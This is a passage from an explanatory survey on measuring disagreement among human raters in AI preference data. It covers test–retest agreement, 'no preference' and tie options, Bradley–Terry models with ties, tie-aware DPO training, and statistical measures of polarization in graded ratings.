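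Abercrombie and colleagues propose that it is. They sort items by two measures, agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with their own earlier label, and suggest a meaning for each combination:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement within raters** | Subjective item, with varied perspectives | Straightforward item |
| **Low agreement within raters** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values across the population |

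Raters split into two firm camps belong in the top left cell, while indifferent, conflicted and careless raters all belong in the bottom left cell.

To test the grid, the researchers took 50 items that the original annotators had disagreed on from each of four existing datasets. They asked US crowdworkers whose first language was English to label every item twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people began, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything.

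| Task | Possible labels | Agreement between raters | Agreement within raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Following from another sentence | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference of a word | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Raters contradicted their own earlier label about a quarter of the time. The researchers had expected the first two tasks to be more subjective than the last two, and raters to be more consistent on them, but the results did not split that way.

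Abercrombie and colleagues do not calculate τ, but the identity applies to their two-label tasks. For offensive language, raters disagreed with each other 31.7 percent of the time and with themselves 25.6 percent of the time. Doubling the 6.1-point difference gives a τ of about 0.12, averaged over the 50 items. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for the reference task. On offensive language, stable differences between raters account for 6.1 of the 31.7 points, or about a fifth of the disagreement. The rest is inconsistency that also appears when one person labels the same text twice.

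This estimate of τ is rough. The 16 raters and 50 items yield 800 repeat pairs, and chance variation in these alone could put τ between 0.06 and 0.18. The true uncertainty is larger because answers from the same rater tend to resemble each other. The items were also unusually contentious. Still, these data suggest that most of the disagreement about offensive language did not come from lasting differences of opinion, though it could easily have looked that way from the first round alone.

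With three labels, the difference no longer equals τ/2. It equals the sum, over the labels, of the variance in raters' chances of choosing that label, so it still measures persistent differences between raters. The difference is largest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Here, that task showed more stable disagreement than judging offensiveness did, although researchers often treat it as objective.

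An earlier experiment on hate speech gave similar results. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers who were fluent in English to label texts as hateful or not, and to label them again at least two weeks later. Among the 22 raters who passed every attention check, raters agreed with each other 64.2 percent of the time and with their own earlier labels 72.3 percent of the time when the text was in the same language. The identity gives a τ of about 0.16. The least consistent rater repeated 20 percent of their labels, and the most consistent repeated 91.6 percent.

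### Why the experts' explanations did not match the grid

Two postdoctoral researchers read the items from the four-task study and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks did not predict where the items fell in the grid, though they should have if the grid worked. Agreement within and between raters hardly differed across the three kinds of item, and the difference was not statistically significant.

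The experts also had low agreement with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment, 0.47 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.02 for reference. Comparing the grid with such unstable expert marks couldn't have confirmed it even if it were sound.

The grid also had only 16 repeat pairs per item, so the estimate of τ for a single evenly split item has a standard error of up to 0.25. Many items probably landed in the wrong cell by chance. The researchers placed 36.5 percent of items in the ambiguous cell, 14.5 percent in the subjective cell, 40 percent in the straightforward cell and 9 percent in the cell for systematic errors. Because τ cannot be negative, raters whose views don't change must agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other,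 so that last cell should be empty if "high" and "low" mean the same for both measures.

The failed test is therefore evidence against inferring a cause from a single item's position. It doesn't affect the average gap between the two kinds of agreement, because that gap is calculated from repeated answers and doesn't depend on expert interpretation.

### Raters who judge their own earlier labels

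A switch doesn't show whether the rater was mistaken the first time, the second time or neither. One remedy is to ask the rater. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Annotators could give more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for an item, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

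The annotators accepted 88.6 percent of their own earlier explanations, and a majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8 percent. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. By this standard, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Removing the explanations that their writers rejected raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so a good part of the variation remained after the annotators reviewed their own explanations.

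The annotators read each other's reasons before judging, so this was not a blind repeat. In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints may cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction, while others had pointed out that the text gives only a lower limit. The annotator then rejected their own label, although two of the other three found the explanation for it acceptable. The annotator may have corrected a slip or been persuaded by a better argument, so the 11 percent rejection rate can't be used as the rate at which people switch labels on a blind repeat.

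The same dataset shows that raters do have lasting habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize which of the four annotators had written a label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the item's content. It was right 57.3 percent of the time from a single annotation and 96.4 percent from the average of 50, compared with 25 percent for guessing. However, the program may often have recognized a way of writing, such as a fondness for long explanations, rather than an opinion about the answer.

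Expertise does not guarantee consistency either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly stable, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 to 0.73, but agreement on the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had devised the scheme. In two of the myths, the later readings often began the same function one step earlier or later. A study of one reader can't establish how people in general behave, but this one shows that a person's judgments of the same text can be more stable in some respects than in others.

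### What can mislead

The identity assumes that only a stable lean connects a rater's two answers, but memory can connect them too. Suppose every rater guesses the first time, and 30 percent remember their answer and repeat it to appear consistent. The other 70 percent guess again, and half of them switch. The switching rate is then 35 percent, and τ appears to be 0.3 although no rater has a lean.

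A longer gap reduces this risk. In most of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, raters repeated their judgments in the same session, when they could easily answer from memory. The researchers cite two earlier experiments that compared several gaps, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew. The researchers chose the two-week wait because of these results.

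Waiting too long creates the opposite problem, because people change their minds. Suppose there are two firm camps of 50, and five members of each cross over between rounds. The totals remain even, ten raters switch, and τ appears to be 0.8, although every rater had a firm view both times. A third round can help, because people who were persuaded will mostly keep their new answer, whereas half of those who guess will switch again. The shares may also move in one direction, for example after a news event, and then the two rounds no longer measure the same μ.

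A careless rater who always clicks on the left will seem to consistently prefer A if A appears on the left in both rounds. If the sides are swapped in the second round, the same rater switches between A and B every time, which lowers the estimate of τ. Drawing the sides at random each time solves the problem, because the rater is then equally likely to pick A or B.

A newer difficulty is that a rater may pass the question to an AI model. Shvets found that three families of models repeated their function labels much more consistently than the expert did, with agreement of 0.50 to 0.85, and suggests that unusually stable labels may be a sign of machine answers. The comparison is uneven because the models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert's were months apart. Still, a few raters who rely on models with different tendencies could make the judgments look firmly split into two groups.

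People can also give stable, genuine answers that differ for reasons other than values, most clearly when a text allows two readings. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and showed each ambiguous pair to nine crowdworkers. One pair states that John and Anna are married and then that they are not a couple. Four workers saw a contradiction and five thought the question was left open. All nine saw a contradiction when the researchers changed the first sentence to "married to each other", and none did when they changed it to "both married".

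Across the ambiguous pairs, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the wording allowed only one reading. When workers saw all the true readings of a sentence written out, an average of 93.7 percent accepted every one. Yet if each worker always took the first reading that came to mind, asking them again would show no switching and a τ near 1, and the split over John and Anna would look like a dispute between firm camps. Rewriting the item, as Liu, Wu and colleagues did, shows that the split came from different readings of the sentence rather than a real dispute.

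Weak preferences cause a similar error. Raters who mildly but consistently prefer short or long answers never switch, so asking them twice doesn't distinguish them from opposing groups with strong views. Measuring how much raters care requires a different kind of question.

### How many repeats does a ranking need?

Some developers want to know which AI model serves people best on average, and asking each person twice may not be enough to find out. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank models by average utility, the average of the scores that users privately assign to each model's answers. They assume that each user's picks follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores that may differ across users and tasks.

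Single picks can give the wrong ranking here. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer A by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale and 30 percent prefer B by three points. The larger group picks A 73 percent of the time and the smaller group 5 percent, so A wins about 53 percent of all picks. But B's average score is higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points, and collecting more single picks would only make A's lead more certain.

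Repeated picks by the same user on the same task show how consistently that user prefers one model. The statistical model converts this consistency into a difference in score. This is a strong assumption, since a user with a slight but perfectly steady preference would count as having a very large one. If one accepts it, the next question is how many repeats are needed when the closest two models differ in average utility by a small amount Δ.

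The obvious method estimates each user's score difference from their picks and averages the results. It needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the number, because the individual estimates are biased. Users' true differences cannot exceed a known limit, and the method cuts off any estimate beyond it. For a user at the limit, this removes overestimates of the size of the difference but leaves underestimates, so the estimate is too small on average. Adding repeats slowly removes this bias, but adding users does not.

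Aiyer and Shao show that better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, so that halving Δ adds a fixed number. They use the fact that if p is a user's chance of picking A, the score difference is proportional to

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The chance that A wins two comparisons in a row is p², the chance that it wins three in a row is p³, and so on. Counting how often such runs occur gives an estimate of each term without first estimating p. The terms that remain after d comparisons shrink exponentially as d grows, so a modest number of repeats is enough.

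No method can do fundamentally better, because d picks per user let an analyst learn nothing about how p varies beyond the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the d-th power. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share all of these averages but have opposite rankings. The same limit explains why three answers could not separate Converse's account from Achen's in the earlier example, but four could.

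Most users don't need to make the full number of comparisons. One method draws a random, usually small, number of comparisons for each user and task, and gives later terms extra weight to compensate for users who stopped early. In simulations with five models, this required between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002, though a few users had to answer many more times. The total number of users and tasks still has to grow roughly with 1/Δ². The repeats must again be independent, which is hard to achieve when the same person sees the same two answers several times in a row.

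Existing data fall well short of this design. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. In that dataset, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and visitors normally vote on a new prompt every time.

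## What do "no preference" answers reveal?

Asking raters twice doesn't show whether they had a preference at all, but a third answer, such as "no preference", lets them report that they had none. Suppose that with this option, 40 of the 100 raters pick A, 40 pick B and 20 pick "no preference".

In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, the share of raters who decline to choose is α, the non-binary share, and the share for A minus the share for B is μ, the average direction. Here α is 0.2 and μ is 0. By their formula, 185 answers are enough to estimate α with a 95 percent chance of an error below 0.1, but the same guarantee for τ, the persistent disagreement, takes thousands of raters.

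The other 80 answers remain ambiguous, since τ could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If τ is 0.8, there are two firm camps of 40, plus 20 raters who never have a preference. If τ is 0, all 100 raters have the same chances on any given day of preferring A (40 percent), preferring B (40 percent) or having no preference (20 percent). A high share of "no preference" answers limits the size of the camps. If 60 raters answer "no preference", τ is at most 0.4. A low share rules out general indifference, but the raters may still be wavering between A and B.

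Repeats and a third option therefore complement each other. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, repeats alone identified the questions with lasting disagreement, and the third option alone identified those where many raters had no preference, but reliably sorting all the questions took both. Asking the three-option question twice provides both kinds of information and also shows whether the same 20 raters decline each time.

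### Do undecided people toss a fair coin?

This reasoning assumes that raters who decline to choose would have guessed if forced to. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption with 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to pick a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin. The table counts answers for the more popular patient in each question.

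| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, 60 people | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | Not offered |
| Coin allowed, 62 people | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If the people who chose the coin would otherwise have guessed, counting each of their answers as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the forced result. That method gives the more popular patient 77 percent, compared with 83 percent in the forced result. Leaving those answers out gives 89 percent. McElfresh and colleagues statistically reject both methods, but their test pools 15 answers from each person, so it may overstate the certainty.

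If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin flip apparently had a leaning they considered too weak to act on. In one case, the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick a patient, but most chose the coin flip when it was offered.

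Such leanings can change who wins. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a survey that X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people can also answer "undecided", X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Six of those seven had voted for X, so splitting the undecided votes evenly would wrongly predict that Y wins the forced choice. Whether Y *should* win depends on what the seven meant by declining to choose.

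### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades before anyone used it to train language models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known extensions. Both keep a positive strength for each option, here a and b, and add one number for the general tendency to tie.

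Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, the judge's impression of the difference between two scores varies around its true value, and the judge declares a tie when the impression is closer to zero than some threshold. If θ is the exponential of that threshold, then:

chance of A = a / (a + θb)

chance of B = b / (b + θa)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

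Davidson (1970) wanted to preserve a property that Rao and Kupper's model loses, namely that the ratio of picks for A to picks for B equals the ratio of their strengths. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two wins:

chance of A = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

chance of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The table shows the difference when A has strength 3 and B has strength 1. Both models use parameter values that make equally strong options tie half the time (θ = 3 and ν = 2).

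| Model | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75% | 25% | None |
| Rao–Kupper | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Davidson | 40% | 13% | 46% |

Neither model can represent both a polarized item and an indifferent one with a single tie parameter. Suppose that on a question about abortion, 49 raters pick A, 49 pick B and 2 call it a tie. On a pair of answers that differ only by a comma, 20 pick A, 20 pick B and 60 call it a tie. A and B are picked equally often in each item, so they must have equal strengths, and Davidson's tie rate simplifies to ν/(2 + ν). A rate of 2 percent requires a ν of about 0.04, and a rate of 60 percent requires a ν of 3. The best shared value is about 0.9, which predicts 31 percent ties for both items. Giving A and B unequal strengths on the abortion question would lower its predicted tie rate, but would also make the predicted picks lopsided. Rao and Kupper's model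 has the same problem, since it requires a θ of 1.04 for the abortion question and 4 for the other item.

Giving every item its own ν solves this, but it requires enough answers per item to estimate a tie rate. Even then, the two items can be distinguished only by their tie rates, not by their scores.

Both models also predict that ties become more common as scores get closer, but the evidence for this is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two AI models, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent across pairs of models with many votes and 21.1 percent among the closely matched pairs. But in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship between how close two models' ratings were and whether a vote was a draw. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37 percent more likely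 for the queries a language model rated easiest and 35 percent more likely for those it rated most objective. Tang and colleagues also predicted votes slightly better when they did not update the models' ratings after draws.

The two analyses use different data and measures of closeness, which may explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues' result is less of a problem for a reward model than for a ranking of AI systems. When a strong and a weak system both answer an easy question correctly, a draw accurately describes their answers, even though it is misleading about the systems.

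### Four meanings of a middle answer

Indifference and inner conflict can both lead a rater to choose "no preference", but there are at least two other reasons:

- **No opinion.** The answers concern a tax rule the rater has never heard of. McElfresh and colleagues give the similar example of a voter who feels unqualified to choose a president.
- **Avoidance.** The rater doesn't want to compare two long texts, or doesn't want to be responsible for the choice. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology which found that people facing moral decisions often prefer to let someone or something else decide.

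Raters may answer "no preference" because the options seem equally good, because they can't decide, because they don't know enough, or because they want to avoid effort. Answers given for any of these reasons count toward α. A questionnaire can offer separate answers for the first three, although a rater who wants to avoid effort may click any of them.

Another method is to ask separately how strong the reasons are on each side. An analyst can then apply the ambivalence formula of Thompson, Zanna and Griffin:

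ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

In its original use, P and N are a person's positive and negative reactions to one thing. For a choice between two options, they can stand for the reasons to choose A over B and the reasons to choose B over A. If raters score each on a scale from 0 to 6, typical results might be:

| Rater | Reasons for A over B | Reasons for B over A | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
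| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Torn | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Firmly for A | 6 | 1 | −1.5 |

If the questions were worded to ask only how good each answer is, a rater who saw two excellent and nearly identical answers would give both high marks and appear torn. The formula doesn't separate indifference from having no opinion, because both produce few reasons on either side.

The small improvement argument suggests a test for indifference based on choices instead of self-reports. Correcting a typo in A should lead only the indifferent raters to switch to choosing A.

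The test has a weakness, which shows in the case of the two patients who differ by one drink a week. The only difference favours the patient who drinks less, so participants had little to be torn about, yet most still chose the coin. They behaved as if they had a threshold like the one in Rao and Kupper's model, but they could see the difference and may have thought it too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. A rater who responds to a small improvement was therefore probably indifferent before, but one who ignores it may be torn or may consider the improvement irrelevant.

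### Why do people choose the coin?

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer people's reasons from the pattern of their choices. Each participant answered 40 kidney questions, again with or without the coin. The researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Five of the models assume that people value each patient by a weighted sum of features and become undecided under a particular condition. The table shows how many people each model fitted best, excluding 26 who could choose the coin but never did.

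| People are undecided when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The patients have similar value | 29 | 26 |
| The patients have very different value | 11 | 31 |
| Both patients have low value | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients have high value | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| (Other models: standard choice model, guessing, neural network) | 36 | 71 |

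When people could choose a coin flip, being undecided between options of similar value was the best explanation for only 29 of the 106 people. Another 22 seemed to choose the coin when both patients had a strong claim. These counts are only a rough guide to any one person's reasons, because on the answers held back for testing, the two leading explanations typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 43 and 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard choice model.

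The model of conflict was not the best fit for anyone when the coin was available, but that model predicts indecision unless one patient is better on every feature. Under it, even someone who cares almost entirely about age would be undecided if drinking favored the other patient. Some inner conflict may instead show up as indecision between two patients with strong claims.

Interpreting repeated answers also depends on how torn people choose when they have to. In interviews about similar kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that eight participants settled hard cases by a single prominent feature. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by how many years each patient would live. Another also used a single feature in the same case but chose the other patient. If people keep using the same tiebreaker, they will repeat their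 answers, and a group of torn raters will look like two firm camps. Repeating a forced choice would not reveal the difference, but offering a "can't decide" option would.

### Conflict and indifference within one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, present a model of choice that distinguishes conflict from indifference. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family. The model separately totals the weighted evidence for A over B and for B over A. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake for the person, and their difference measures how clearly one option is ahead.

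If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent, as they might be about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is large enough but the difference is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict, as they might be when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers. With both thresholds at 0.25, for example:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Difference | State |
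|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | In conflict |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prefers A |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it gives the first two people the same chance of picking A. The ambivalence formula, like Flanigan and Si's model, uses both the sum and the difference. It equals half the sum minus the absolute difference.

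Flanigan and Si then simulated an algorithm that learns a person's priorities from forced comparisons. Each decision was a choice among five candidates with five features each, and the simulated person gave each feature a weight. The algorithm assumed Bradley–Terry, but the person followed another rule when undecided. They measured the value lost by using the learned weights as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst choices.

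| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Decisions are barely worse on average, but the learned weights can be badly wrong in particular cases, and they misrepresent what the person values. When the simulated person relied on their top priority to break ties, the algorithm overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs.

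Letting the person report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, an algorithm that used these reports had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced choices, the error was 0.16, even though the simulated person answered exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. When the algorithm discarded every undecided answer, the error was 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it places the person's weights within a narrow range.

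Letting the person report conflict and indifference separately, rather than only a general "undecided", made almost no difference. The algorithm had access to the features of both candidates, so it could probably often infer which state was more likely. An analyst who doesn't know what raters care about lacks that advantage. The simulations also assume that people report indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may overuse the option to save effort.

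### Training AI systems on ties

Most work on ties in AI training has the more practical aim of keeping pairs that developers would otherwise throw away. Much of it concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the model's starting point. The resulting gap, called the margin, serves as a difference in scores. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 language models discarded pairs of similar answers before DPO.

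Forcing raters to choose on tied pairs also distorts the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate the effect in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assuming that people follow Rao and Kupper's model but must pick an answer at random when they perceive a tie. With θ at 3, a true lead of 2 points appears as about 1.6. A true difference of zero stays at zero, so their proposed correction doesn't help interpret an even split.

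Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping ties when training models for translation and summarization. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. Versions of DPO based on Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model performed about as well as DPO without ties, while staying closer to the original language model.

When Chen and colleagues trained a translation model only on clear preferences, its margins on new tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so the model strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. Training with ties under Rao and Kupper's model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in a reward model for generated video, where plain Bradley–Terry often gives the two videos in a tied pair very different scores.

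The gains in general performance are less clear. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on data with 0 to 30 percent ties. Their method, which also follows Rao and Kupper, had a higher average than DPO on six standard benchmarks at every proportion of ties. But it also scored higher when the data contained no ties, and Llama 3's best average, 71.13 percent, barely exceeded the 71.06 percent it had before preference training. On votes from human users, including 17 percent ties raised the method's accuracy in predicting preferences from 76.8 to 78.5 percent. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) also found that adding some tied pairs helps a reward model learn. In *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, including ties had small and inconsistent effects.

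Many of the ties in these experiments did not come from people. Chen and colleagues used pairs with similar automatic quality scores, Guo and colleagues mostly used answers that GPT-4 had scored equally, and Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties. These experiments therefore show how to train on answers of nearly equal quality, but offer little evidence about raters who are torn or have no opinion.

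A newer method, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), doesn't require anyone to label ties. During training, it uses the language model's own margin to estimate whether each recorded preference is correct, reversed or really a tie. The more a pair looks like a tie, the more the method pushes its margin toward zero. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the training pairs with equally good answers, the resulting model won 68.5 percent of comparisons against one trained on the same data with ordinary DPO. On the original data, removing the tie category lowered the average win rate only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent.

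Cho and colleagues also applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for pairs on which raters were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed, and 0.100 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. They count this as a success because the method detects disagreement as well as ties. The differences are small, but they mean that the method treats disagreement somewhat like indifference. If the raters are split into two camps with strong preferences, pushing the margin toward zero removes any lean toward either camp's answer and leaves no record that those preferences were strong.

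## Do graded ratings show whether there are two camps?

A graded scale lets raters report how far they lean as well as which way. Suppose the 100 raters compare A and B on a five-point scale, where 1 means that A is much better, 3 that the two are equally good, and 5 that B is much better. Here are four possible results:

| Set | Ratings of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the middle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
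| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wide split | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Narrow split | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Each set has a mean of 3, so a developer who keeps only the average cannot tell them apart. A forced choice would also hide the differences, because all four sets would split about evenly if raters at the midpoint chose at random. The full ratings look very different, but a dataset may contain thousands of items, so researchers often summarize the shape of each item's ratings in one number. The common measures differ on which of the four sets counts as divided.

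### Four measures of shape

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 when all raters choose the middle rating, 2 for the flat set, 4 for the wide split and 1 for the narrow split. The narrow split has half the variance of the flat set, even though it has two separate groups and the flat set has no visible groups.

Some standard statistics for agreement between annotators produce the same ordering. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes one of them, Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If an analyst measures disagreement by squared differences, an item's observed disagreement is proportional to its variance, so the flat set counts as having twice as much disagreement as the narrow split.

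The bimodality coefficient is an attempt to detect two peaks. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula for n ratings:

(skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Skewness measures how lopsided the ratings are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution. In large samples, the coefficient's denominator is the kurtosis. For the flat set, the average fourth power is (16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16)/5 = 6.8, the kurtosis is 6.8/2² = 1.7, and the coefficient is 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

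Researchers usually take values above 5/9, or about 0.556, as a sign of two peaks, so the flat set counts as two-peaked. The cutoff is the value for a uniform distribution on a continuous scale, which has a kurtosis of 1.8. Having only five scale points lowers the kurtosis and raises the coefficient above the cutoff. With the correction for a sample of 100, the flat set still scores 0.559.

Van der Eijk's agreement A runs from −1 for a wide split to 1 for full agreement. Ruedin (2023) explains in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* how to calculate it by cutting the histogram into horizontal layers. If 100 ratings on a five-point scale are distributed 10–20–40–20–10, the first layer has 10 ratings at every point, the second has 10 at each of the three middle points, and the third has the remaining 20 at point 3. A layer that covers the whole scale scores 0, one that covers three neighbouring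 points out of five scores 0.5, and one that covers a single point scores 1. Weighting each score by the layer's share of the ratings gives A = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

Layers with gaps score lower. The program *R/agreement.R* goes through every set of three scale points, in order, and looks for sets with exactly two occupied points. It counts how often the empty point is at one end (T) and how often it is between the other two (G). For K scale points, of which S are occupied, the layer's score is:

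((K − 2)T − (K − 1)G) / ((K − 2)(T + G)) × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

In the narrow split, T is 2 and G is 1, so A is 2/9 × 3/4, or about 0.17. In the wide split, T is 0 and G is 3, so A is −4/3 × 3/4, or −1.

The newest of the four measures is the normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), from Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*. In a histogram with only one peak, the bars never rise as you move outward from the highest bar in either direction. The nDFU is the largest rise from one bar to the next along the way, divided by the height of the highest bar. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) points out that the measure cannot exceed 0.5 without this division. Both splits have an nDFU of 1. The flat set has no rise, so the formula gives 0, although Pavlopoulos and Likas mention uniform distributions as an example of a score of 1.

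| Measure | All in the middle | Flat | Wide split | Narrow split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bimodality coefficient, large sample | Undefined | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement A (lower means more divided) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.17 |
| nDFU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The flat set scores as more divided than the narrow split on variance and A, but less divided on the bimodality coefficient and nDFU. The last two measures don't depend on the distance between the peaks, so the narrow split gets the same score as the wide one.

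Pfister and colleagues show that a lopsided distribution with one peak can exceed the bimodality coefficient's cutoff. Ratings of 70–15–8–5–2, for example, fall steadily from a single peak but have a large-sample coefficient of 0.79. Like divisiveness for rankings, the coefficient also doesn't reflect the size of the camps. If 95 raters choose 1 and five choose 5, the coefficient is still 1, while A is 0.8 and nDFU is 0.05.

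### What should count as polarization?

The conflict between variance and the measures of clustering is partly a disagreement about what polarization means. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an influential answer in 1994. As Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, explain, their model adds up the antagonism that each person feels toward everyone else. Antagonism grows with the distance between two people's positions (alienation) and with the number of people who share one's own position (identification). If πᵢ is the share of people at position yᵢ, the standard version of the index is the sum over all ordered pairs of positions of:

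πᵢ^(1 + α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The number α sets how much identification matters. Esteban and Ray's first axiom concerns one large group and two smaller, equal groups that are close to each other. If the two small groups merge at the midpoint between them, polarization must rise. Suppose 60 raters choose 1, 20 choose 3 and 20 choose 5. If the last two groups both move to 4, the variance falls from 2.56 to 2.16, because the ratings are closer together. With α at 1, the index rises from 0.61 to 0.72, because the other 40 raters now form a single group.

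The other two axioms also require polarization to rise when three groups become more like two. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol translate all three axioms into conditions on how individuals feel. The first requires identification to have some effect, so α cannot be zero. The second requires each further step of distance to add at least as much alienation as the one before, and the third limits which values of α can go with a given kind of alienation. Duclos, Esteban and Ray adapt the approach to continuous distributions and require that squeezing a single group closer together never increases polarization. This rules out some measures, because squeezing a group reduces alienation but raises identification.

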